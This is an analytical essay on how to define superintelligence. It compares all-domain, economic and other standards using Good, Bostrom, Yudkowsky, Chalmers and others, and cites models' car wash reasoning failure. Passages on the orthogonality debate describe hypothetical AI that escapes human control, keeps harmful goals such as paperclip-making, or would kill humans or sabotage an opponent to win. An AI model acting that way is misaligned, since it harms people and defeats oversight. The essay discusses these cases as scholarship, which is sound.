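# Defining superintelligence: better than humans in all areas, or in the areas that matter most

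## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance. The word could cover a biologically enhanced human mind, but writers today nearly always mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), a computer system with such an intellect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in 2014, which requires superiority "in virtually all domains of interest". Other definitions require less, or something different. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote in late 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". The article adds that there is no universally agreed technical threshold for it.

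A definition of superintelligence has to settle whether a system that outperforms every living scientist and engineer still qualifies if it fails at simple everyday reasoning. Suppose a system designs better drugs and chips than anyone has managed, and proves theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades. Its owner tells it that he wants to get his car washed at a car wash 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The system recommends walking, although almost any adult would see that he has to bring the car.

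People who agree on every fact about the system can still disagree about whether it is superintelligent. Someone who takes the word to mean better than humans at everything will say it isn't, because an ordinary person has better judgement in at least one everyday matter. Someone who uses the word for systems that could remake industry or shift power between states will say it is, and will regard the car wash example as a curiosity.

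AI models have made the car wash mistake in practice. The question comes from a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The company Opper AI tried it on 53 models, and most gave the same answer, according to *BrainBench* (2026). *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) documents the error in Gemini and DeepSeek and attributes it to the stated distance, which steers the models towards the best way of covering 50 metres, so the answer leaves out the car. All these tests predate the models of autumn 2026, which may well pass. But in October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, still saw the same general pattern. He told an audience in India that AI models "are already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but can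 fall short in aspects of common sense, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*.

Many researchers use "jagged" to describe an uneven profile of abilities, far above human level in some domains and below it in others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which is strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge but poor at storing long-term memories. This unevenness causes practical problems for users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants considerably on some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

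People's abilities are uneven too, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) identifies a difference in how people and AI systems cope with their weaknesses. A student who procrastinates and gets a bad mark can work harder, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept using a failing strategy on a chess task even though it could have checked its positions with a chess library that was already loaded. How much a gap matters therefore depends partly on whether the system can work around it.

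### The five choices

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people wrongly think they share a goal because they share a term. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs roughly as well as a human across most cognitive tasks, but they name "superintelligence" among the terms with the same problem. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, attributes this problem to what definitions leave out. For example, the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends on unstated decisions about which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the test allows.

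Anyone who defines superintelligence makes five such decisions, openly or not:

- which domains count;
- which humans form the comparison group;
- how large the margin over them must be;
- how much time and money the system may use, and how many copies of it may run;
- what the unit is: one model, a model with tools, or a collective.

A cognitive domain is a kind of mental work that one can test on its own, such as arithmetic, planning a journey or guessing what another person feels. One definition might require a system to be better than humans at everything from algebra to comforting a friend, while another might require this only in science and engineering. There is no agreed list of domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or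 actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. One could equally divide mental work by subject, such as law and medicine, or by occupation.

The way a list divides abilities can by itself determine whether a system counts as superintelligent. Burnell and colleagues put commonsense knowledge under memory, alongside specialist knowledge of science, law and medicine. A system with encyclopaedic knowledge could therefore score very high on memory overall and still tell someone who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash. If everyday judgement were listed separately, the same system would fail in that area.

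Whether a machine is "better than humans" also depends on which humans it is compared with. A chess program of good club strength easily beats the median adult but loses to every grandmaster. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report the percentage of that sample a system outperforms on each faculty. This method is suited to testing whether a machine has reached ordinary human ability. It is less useful for superintelligence because a representative sample would contain few of the world's best physicists or negotiators, and Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

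Some researchers doubt that a definition can rely on comparison with humans. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot be the basis for a theoretical definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes instead measuring how quickly and efficiently a system adapts to important tasks, including tasks humans cannot do. This removes the need for a comparison group, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

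A definition also has to settle how much better than humans a superintelligence must be. A program that wins 55 games out of 100 against the world champion is better than any human at chess, but one that wins all 100 after giving up a rook at the start of each is far better. Game results provide a ready scale for measuring the margin, but it is much harder to say what being twice as good as the best human would mean in legal advice or moral judgement. A definition that requires a large margin in every domain needs some way to measure it in those areas too.

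A test also has to set limits on time, money and copies. A system that needs a month of computation costing a billion dollars to out-argue the best lawyer would pass a test with no spending limit but fail one that allows only a lawyer's fee. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, separates "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost" for this reason. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it anyway, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. An operator with enough computers can also run many copies of the same trained system, and a thousand copies of a good engineer may finish work that one brilliant engineer could not. The human side needs limits too, since an expert can do much more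 in ten years than in ten minutes.

The choice of what to count as the system is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Developers rarely release a bare model, the trained network alone. They add instructions, search tools and software for running code, and may let it call on other AI systems. A language model that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers can get every product right with a calculator, so an assessment of its arithmetic depends on whether the calculator counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and nobody uses the bare model anyway. They acknowledge that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then varies with the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a computer. They also acknowledge that a test of memory for historical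 events measures searching instead if it permits an internet search. They say the human participants should at least have the same tools.

Even the wording of the instructions can change the result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when its instructions consisted only of a template for structured reasoning. With the same template inside longer instructions of the kind a commercial product uses, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials for one version and 6 of 20 for another. Any claim about whether "Sonnet 4.6" has this piece of common sense therefore has to specify the instructions the model was given. On a much larger scale, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) allows a collective of millions of instances to count as a single superintelligence.

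These decisions affect each other. The laboratory in the opening example could add a second model whose only task is to catch everyday blunders. The car wash objection would still apply if the unit is the original model, but not if it is the combined system, in which case the person who said no would have to find another gap or say yes.

### AGI, superintelligence and narrow superhuman systems

AGI and superintelligence are separate terms because the range of a system's abilities is separate from their level. A system qualifies as AGI if it can do most of what an ordinary human mind can do, about as well. Such a system could still be much worse at physics than a leading physicist. Superintelligence requires performance far above the human level, and the disagreement is over how many areas that performance must cover.

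A chess engine beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. It is a narrow superhuman system, meaning one that surpasses all humans in only one or a few domains, and few people would call it superintelligent. The scientist-engineer in the opening example is harder to classify because its domains are so numerous and important, and there is no obvious number of domains at which a narrow system becomes a general one.

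AGI and superintelligence differ in meaning but might arrive close together, because AI abilities are uneven. Suppose AGI meant at least human level in every domain, a stricter standard than "most tasks". A system would meet it only when its weakest ability reached human level, and by then its stronger abilities would already have passed that level and presumably kept improving. A machine with today's recall and reading speed that acquired ordinary common sense would still have recall and reading speed that no human has. AI Impacts made this argument more than a decade ago and remarked that such a machine might seem less "human-level" than "very super-human". Under the looser standard the effect is weaker, since a system may qualify with some weaknesses left, but Genewein and colleagues still expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. This does not guarantee that the system would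 far exceed humans in every domain, since the last ability to reach human level may stay there for some time.

AI Impacts also considered counting a machine as human-level when its strengths make up for its gaps, so that it is worth as much as a human overall. It set the idea aside because value is a poor guide to intelligence. A company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, for example. It cautions that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any system is human-level in every skill.

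### What a definition is for

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one that fits a purpose. Aguilera Briones takes this approach to AGI, asking what the term would have to satisfy to serve its purpose rather than what it really means. The purpose of the term "superintelligence" varies with the speaker, since people use it to describe systems, to forecast, to regulate and to warn.

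A researcher who wants to describe a system needs detail, which the ten scores that Burnell and colleagues propose would provide whether or not anyone called the system intelligent. A legislator could do little with the scores until someone had set a threshold and defended it.

Forecasters need an event that judges can later recognise. The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI of 2016 and 2022 asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts describes as the time when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition makes most of the necessary choices explicit. It covers all tasks except those, like jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and it requires machines to outperform human workers without help and at lower cost. It does not define superintelligence, because machines could meet it by outperforming workers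 only slightly. The surveys also told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Such wording can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and an even chance of full automation of labour only by 2116, although many lay readers would think the two are the same.

Regulation needs a test that a company can apply before building or releasing a system and that an inspector can repeat. "Better than humans in virtually all domains" may accurately describe the system people fear, but an inspector would have nothing to check until that system exists. It also matters who sets the threshold. Aguilera Briones writes that whoever sets it decides when people can say the technology has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger or defer regulation. A threshold written by a company that profits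 from the answer is not necessarily wrong, but Aguilera Briones would have governments examine the author's interest along with the wording.

Someone who wants to warn the public needs the word "superintelligence" to apply while there is still time to act, so they have reason to prefer a definition that a system can meet with some gaps remaining in its abilities. If the definition also requires the system to be good at washing cars, it might not apply until years after the system had overtaken every chemist. But a loose definition can lead to false alarms, and people who have heard several may ignore the next one. What to leave out also depends on the danger in question. AI Impacts suggests ignoring running costs when the worry is that an AI might use illicit means to acquire resources, and including them when the worry is about jobs, since employers will not replace a worker with a machine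 that costs a thousand times as much.

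## Superior in virtually every domain

The oldest and most demanding definition of superintelligence requires a machine to surpass humans in all domains, or very nearly all. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He called it "ultraintelligent", but "superintelligent" has since replaced that word. Most later writers who hold this standard have kept his idea but softened the word "all".

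### How the wording changed

Good's definition allows no exceptions. He did not list the intellectual activities it covers, but he singled out the design of machines. A machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine than itself, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He knew that the computers of his day did not surpass people at everything. The online library organism.earth quotes him as saying that machines lead in the speed and accuracy of routine calculation while people lead in imagination, and an ultraintelligent machine would have to lead in both.

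Nick Bostrom proposed a softer wording in a December 1997 draft of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and kept it in the published paper (Bostrom, 1998). He requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The word "practically" allows a few exceptions, but Bostrom specifies that the intellect must master scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Computers of the 1990s were very poor at all three, so the definition clearly excludes a very fast calculator. His contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) similarly counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as part of intelligence, along with "book-smarts".

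The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, omits the three named fields. He tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). "Virtually all domains" means much the same as the earlier "practically every field", but "of interest" is new. "Performance" is also new, and emphasizes what the intellect achieves, whereas "smarter" could also refer to something about the mind itself.

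Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, went back towards Good's "all". Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum last revised in 2016, grades a machine's performance separately in each domain:

- subhuman: worse than most humans;
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time;
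- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin;
- optimal: as good as it is possible to be.

A superintelligence, by his rule, is strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. A system that outdid the world's best negotiators in most talks but occasionally lost to them would be only weakly superhuman at negotiation, so it would not qualify, however well it did in other domains.

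In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares describe intelligence in terms of two kinds of work, predicting what will happen and choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome, which they call steering. This division applies across subjects. A doctor predicts how a disease will develop and steers the patient towards recovery, and investors and diplomats also do both. Being superior in every domain would then mean predicting and steering better than people do in all of them.

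The attraction of this approach is that prediction has a common scale. The book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains that AI developers reward a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it stays dry. One who always says 0.5 scores −0.69 either way. If it really rains on a fraction q of such days, a forecaster who always gives rain the probability p earns an average score of

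q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q. Exaggeration and timidity both lower the score, so the rule works equally well for forecasts of rain, elections or chemical reactions. Steering is harder to score because one first has to know which outcome the system was aiming for.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this approach merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but cannot clear the traffic. The article argues that if intelligence includes steering by definition, then every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, which assumes a conclusion that ought to depend on evidence. This is a fair objection to any argument that goes straight from "highly intelligent" to "dangerous". It is less damaging to the all-areas standard,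 because one can score prediction and steering separately. A system that predicts superbly but steers badly fails to meet the standard, and whether any real system does both well remains an empirical question.

The best-known public wording comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description appears in an introductory paragraph about the goals of AI companies. The call for a prohibition, which is the part people sign, uses the word "superintelligence" without defining it.

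The institute has also used a weaker wording in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". News reports may strengthen the wording. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* opens with technology that could outperform humans "at every cognitive task" and then quotes the petition. On a list of a thousand tasks, AI would have to outperform humans at all of them to meet "every", but at only 501 to meet "most". "Essentially all" lies somewhere near the top of that range, but nobody has specified the number.

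### What "virtually", "of interest" and "optimal" repair

Taken literally, Good's definition excludes every possible machine if tic-tac-toe counts as an intellectual activity. Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe without mistakes, and two players who make no mistakes always draw, so no machine can far surpass such an adult at the game. Good obviously did not intend this, and the later definitions avoid the problem in different ways.

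Yudkowsky's "optimal" is the most precise fix for domains where people already perform as well as possible. A superintelligence doesn't have to beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, only play perfectly. This exemption doesn't excuse a system that performs worse than people. But outside games and simple sums, we seldom know what the best possible performance is. Nobody can prove that a legal brief or a conversation with a grieving friend could not have been better. In such domains a system has to be strongly superhuman, because no one could confirm that it was optimal.

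"Virtually" allows a few exceptions of any kind, including tic-tac-toe. Unlike "optimal", it also permits real weaknesses, so a system that designed better drugs than any chemist but wrote mediocre limericks might still qualify. But the word is vague, because it doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed or how serious they can be.

The phrase "of interest" excludes domains that hardly anyone would want to test. For example, each of us knows better than anyone else what we dreamt last night, and we would keep that advantage over any machine that could not read our minds. That would be a silly reason to deny that the machine is superintelligent. But people differ in which domains interest them, and an employer, an army general and a poet would draw up different lists. If "of interest" came to mean "worth paying for", the all-areas standard would become an economic one without any change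 in its wording.

Tic-tac-toe also shows that the limits of a domain can be uncertain. Yudkowsky distinguishes the abstract game, in which a superintelligence can only draw, from a real game against a person. In the real game, he writes, a machine strongly motivated to win might sabotage its opponent. Real players can also be tired or distracted, so the real game leaves a great deal of room for superhuman play, which is impossible in the abstract game. Judging whether a machine is optimal at a task therefore requires deciding which of its possible moves belong to the task.

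### The case for requiring every domain

The main reason for such a broad standard is that machines surpassed humans in single domains long ago. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a later program from Google, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi. Erler and Müller give both as examples of what Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence. Teaching AlphaZero ten more board games would not have enabled it to plan a holiday. People who worry or dream about superintelligence have in mind something that can work on whatever problem comes up, as a human can, and a definition that ignores breadth would not distinguish it from AlphaZero.

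In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon explain why breadth may be a different kind of ability and more than a long list of skills. They point out that a chess program optimises its play but has no information about the world beyond the board. A human player can step outside the game, as when an adult playing a small child decides that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. On this view, a system could outperform humans at a thousand separate tasks and still be unable to tell which task matters now.

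A second advantage is that the all-areas standard does not require a single measure of intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers needed one for his version of Good's argument. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he assumes for simplicity that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and admits that people might question this. Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, had already criticized a talk in which he presented the idea, complaining that he relied on an unspecified quantity "G", which he linked to an equally unspecified set of cognitive capacities.

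If a definition requires a system to score well above the best human in every domain, nobody has to decide how many points in chemistry are worth one point in poetry. That decision is a serious problem for definitions that average over tasks. It is still difficult to measure the margin within each domain, and the word "virtually" brings back some of the need to weigh domains against each other, since someone has to judge whether a domain where the system falls short is important.

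Generality may also allow a system to remove its own weaknesses. If it is better than any engineer at designing AI systems, it can presumably design a successor, or an extra component, that handles whatever it does badly. Good's "all" includes machine design, so this inference needs no further assumption. "Virtually all" could leave machine design out, but defenders of that standard can name it as a required domain.

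A critic can answer that this argument supports requiring superiority only in designing AI, since that ability lets a system improve everything else, and that it gives no reason to require social skills as well. I think many holders of the standard would reply that a system has to notice a weakness before it can repair it, and has to recognise when the repair has worked. A machine with no sense of what comforts a grieving person might train a component to do so and not realise that the result was awful. Claude Code's failure on the chess task suggests that a system can have the ability to repair a weakness without the tendency to do so.

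The case for this definition is strongest when it considers people's position, because no one can correct a machine that knows better in every domain. Yudkowsky explains this in terms of efficiency. A superintelligence may misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a human should not be able to predict the direction of its error. For example, a human could not expect it to guess 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have considered that. Yudkowsky compares anyone who expects to do better with someone who claims to foresee, without private information, that Microsoft's shares will rise by 20 per cent in six months.

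The same applies to plans. If we expect a machine whose goal is to maximise some quantity U to follow plan π₀, but we can think of another plan, π₁, with a higher expected value of U, then by Yudkowsky's standard we should doubt that a superintelligence would choose π₀. It might choose π₁ or a better plan that we have not thought of. Almost any adult could improve on the advice to walk to the car wash, so the models that gave it were not superintelligent in this sense, however well they scored in mathematics. People might still find and exploit such mistakes in a system that met a looser definition, but they could not count on finding any in a system that met this one.

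### The last-domain objection

If superintelligence means being better than humans in all areas, one surviving human skill could disqualify a system that had already transformed the world. Darrell West, who studies technology at the Brookings Institution, told CBS News in September 2026 that people are still better at skills such as multitasking. If that remained true for another thirty years while machines took over scientific research, ran most companies and planned military campaigns, superintelligence would still not have arrived under this definition, because a parent could still cook dinner while supervising homework better than any machine.

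Bostrom's 1998 paper contains a real case with the same structure. He denies that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, even though they can do things that no individual can. One of his reasons is that they are not intellects. His other reason is that they do much worse than a human brain in many fields, and his example is that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The scientific community eradicated smallpox and put people on the Moon with the help of engineers and governments. It would be odd to think that the most important thing about it, when we consider its power, is that it cannot chat. (Bostrom's 2014 book does allow for a collective form of superintelligence.)

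Erler and Müller expect that even domain-specific superintelligences could cause significant social disruption and make many occupations less relevant, including, to some extent, professional ethics.

The usual reply is that "virtually" in Bostrom's 2014 definition and "essentially all" in the petition leave room for a few exceptions. A lone human lead in multitasking would surely be one. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but it works less well when we ask how to count exceptions, since that again depends on the list of domains. Multitasking would be one exception among the thousands of tasks in an occupational database, but it could leave a system short in one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, and it is unclear whether nine out of ten is "virtually all".

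Counting domains also gives a harmless exception the same weight as one that could affect who is in charge. If people remain better only at writing limericks, they have no influence over a system that surpasses them elsewhere. If they remain better only at noticing that a plan rests on a false assumption, they may be able to stop it. Applying "virtually" sensibly therefore requires a judgement of how much a missing domain matters, which the definition does not provide.

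Another reply, based on Good's argument, is that humans would not keep their lead in the last domain for long. A system that had transformed science could apply its abilities to multitasking and soon overtake us there too. That may be right for many skills, but it depends on why the system lags behind. A shortage of training data or a lack of interest in the task might be easy to overcome, but some skills may need years of practice in the physical world, which faster thinking does not necessarily shorten.

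The objection applies most strongly to Yudkowsky's version, which has no "virtually". He writes that many or most problems in making AI safe should appear before full superintelligence, and that assuming a superintelligence is usually sufficient to raise such a problem but rarely necessary. He advises people to name the particular ability that causes the problem. On this approach, it does no harm if a machine that has transformed the world doesn't count as superintelligent, because the label was never supposed to mark the point at which danger begins. This is consistent, and it seems to me the better approach for theoretical work, but it gives up the way most of the public uses the word. People who sign a petition against superintelligence presumably want it to cover a machine that runs the world, even if that machine can't multitask.

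### Consciousness and understanding

Every example so far has been a task that can be done well or badly. Some people would say that a superintelligence also needs something else, such as an inner life, and that a machine without one only appears intelligent.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require consciousness. His draft, Bostrom (1997), leaves open whether the superintelligence is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. The 1998 revision also leaves open whether it has subjective experience. In the 2014 book, as quoted by Müller and Cannon, he is "noncommittal" about qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the way red looks. An endnote extends this to "true intentionality", the capacity of thoughts to be about something. Bostrom takes no position because he is concerned with what causes a superintelligence to exist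 and what it then does.

Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, also sets consciousness aside here. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect emulation of a human brain might not have a mind or be intelligent. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Chalmers responds to these objections by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour and behavioural dispositions alone, meaning a system's physical outputs, including those it would produce in situations that have not arisen.

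Chalmers's reason is that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". A fusion reactor designed by a machine would produce the same electricity whether or not the machine felt anything. An awkward consequence of the stipulation is that Block's look-up table would count as intelligent if its replies were good enough. Chalmers can accept this because he does not claim to analyse the everyday concept of intelligence. He also argues that a system that duplicates our internal computational structure as well as our outputs would duplicate consciousness and understanding.

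Another reason to keep consciousness off the list of domains is that one cannot outperform somebody at having experiences as one can at chess. Testers can ask a machine to describe the taste of a lemon, or to tell from a letter whether its writer is lonely, and judges can compare its answers with human ones. People probably rely on experience to do these things, but the test would measure only the answers, not whether the machine had any experience. Anyone who wants to require consciousness has to add it as a separate condition.

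"Understanding" is more difficult because, in one sense of the word, behaviour can show whether someone understands. A teacher who says that a pupil doesn't understand fractions means that the pupil fails when the questions look different from those in the book. A performance definition can and should include this kind of understanding, since a system that fails on unfamiliar questions is not superior in the domain. The car wash question exposed this kind of failure. The definition leaves out the further kind of understanding that Searle thought was missing from the Chinese room even when every answer was right.

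Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would need some physical embodiment of meaning as well as of memory, a view he based on a theory of how groups of brain cells represent ideas. But this was a claim about how to build such a machine, and he did not include meaning in his definition. If somebody built a machine that surpassed us without embodying meaning, his theory would be wrong, but the machine would still be ultraintelligent.

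### Wisdom and moral judgement

Bostrom's 1998 definition mentions general wisdom, and it is hard to see how a list of "domains of interest" could leave out wisdom or ethics. Both concern which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. Müller and Cannon argue that including them creates a problem for a well-known argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. For instance, a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on a suitable reading of "intelligence", but they think the word changes meaning between the two.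 In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the human kind but greater in every respect, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill in finding means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon argue that if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them. A mind that greatly exceeds ours in every domain should be able to do so too, so it is unclear why it would go on making paperclips. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, the first premise becomes doubtful, because a system with a fixed task cannot go beyond it. Those who warn of the danger suppose that a vastly improved Go program could realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and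 Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could realise the first but not the second.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts. He agrees that ethical reasoning is a domain of interest and that a superintelligence must be able to do it, but he denies that doing it would change the machine's goal. To decide whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, the machine needs some criterion for "better". As long as its goal is paperclips, the criterion is the number of paperclips. Giving up the goal would usually produce fewer of them, so the machine keeps its goal after reflecting on it.

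Häggström thinks that if we told the machine that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, it could work out that both claims are true and still not care. He argues that it would care only if there were an objectively true morality, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it would compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström is sceptical but does not rule them out, and he concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable goals like paperclip-making are possible.

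Müller and Cannon anticipated this kind of reply. They concede that an AI might see that its goals are wrong but lack the motivation to change them. However, they doubt that moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and they think anyone who relies on that possibility has to argue for it. They also admit that they could be mistaken and that the risk deserves investigation.

The two sides agree more about the definition than their dispute suggests. Both accept that an intellect superior in virtually all domains of interest would be able to reason about ethics, but they disagree about whether good reasoning would lead to good conduct. A definition that includes "better than humans at ethics" therefore has to specify whether it means judgement or conduct. Judgement seems clearly the more useful reading, since it allows that a superintelligence might give excellent moral advice and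 still behave monstrously. If the definition required good conduct, a machine that outwits everyone and does terrible things would not count as superintelligent, and the word would no longer cover the case that people most want to warn about.

Even on that reading, there is no agreed test of who is better at ethics. We can judge chess players by their results and forecasters by the weather that follows, but marking an ethics exam requires the right answers, and philosophers disagree about whether such answers exist, let alone what they are. Without them, we can still pick a standard, such as Häggström's examples of the Ten Commandments or the balance of pleasure over suffering, and test how well a system works out what it implies. We could then find that a machine is better than any rabbi or economist at applying a particular code, but this would not show that the code was right.

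Some philosophers have proposed moral AI advisers that take the user's own stated values as the standard. Erler and Müller describe a version that would use superhuman information processing to work out what those values imply. They think certifying such advisers need not be intractable, since standardised tests of critical thinking and university courses in ethics already exist, and a panel of moral experts could help design the procedure. This seems feasible for basic competence, because examiners can check whether an adviser contradicts itself, overlooks someone a decision would harm, or gets the facts wrong. But an adviser could pass all these checks and still be very good at helping a user with cruel values act on them.

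Another problem with treating a human panel's majority view as correct is that a machine can at best agree with the panel, and any moral insight beyond the panel's counts as a mistake. An early opponent of slavery would have done badly on a test marked by slave-owners. But a machine that disagrees with us may also be wrong, and the disagreement can be drastic. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's book in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, which would destroy human brains. Examiners who are worse at ethics than the machine would have no independent way to show that this is a catastrophic error, though most people would call it one.

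Wisdom is slightly easier to test, at least where it concerns a person's own life. Erler and Müller separate morality from what philosophers call prudence, which covers becoming happier, healthier or more successful. A study could compare people who followed a machine's advice on careers and marriage with people who consulted a trusted friend, and ask both groups how things had gone. It would take decades, and the participants might not agree on what a good life is. But it would produce a kind of evidence that is hard to imagine for the question of whether pleasure is all that matters.

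A system could pass every test of this sort without settling whether it has moral status, which means mattering for its own sake, so that others can wrong it by hurting or destroying it. Many people think that moral status depends on whether a being can feel, and Bostrom notes that subjective experience might matter greatly for some moral questions, though his definition does not address it. Suffering does not require great intellectual ability, since a mouse can suffer. A machine that surpassed every chemist might feel nothing, in which case switching it off would harm it no more than switching off a calculator. If Chalmers is right about internal structure, finding out whether the machine feels anything would require examining how it computes its answers, because comparing its performance with ours would not show this.

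## Superior in economically valuable work

The economic standard counts only work that people pay for, and usually requires superiority in most of it. A human lead in a skill such as multitasking therefore need not stop a machine from counting as superintelligent. The standard is modeled on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

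In the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous" excludes a tool that works well only under constant supervision. "Most" permits many failures, but the Charter does not specify whether to count tasks, hours or wages. A system that did badly at the best-paid work could outperform people at 60 per cent of tasks, but those tasks might account for only 40 per cent of wages. This ambiguity affects OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody could tell whether a rival had reached that point without deciding what "most economically valuable work" covers.

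OpenAI has also described AGI without an economic test. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is much closer to the all-areas standard.

### From AGI to superintelligence

A system could meet the Charter's definition by outperforming human workers only slightly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sets a much higher standard, describing superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would be more skilled than experts in most fields and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". They wrote this as a forecast, but it can easily be read as a definition with two conditions, on the quality and quantity of work.

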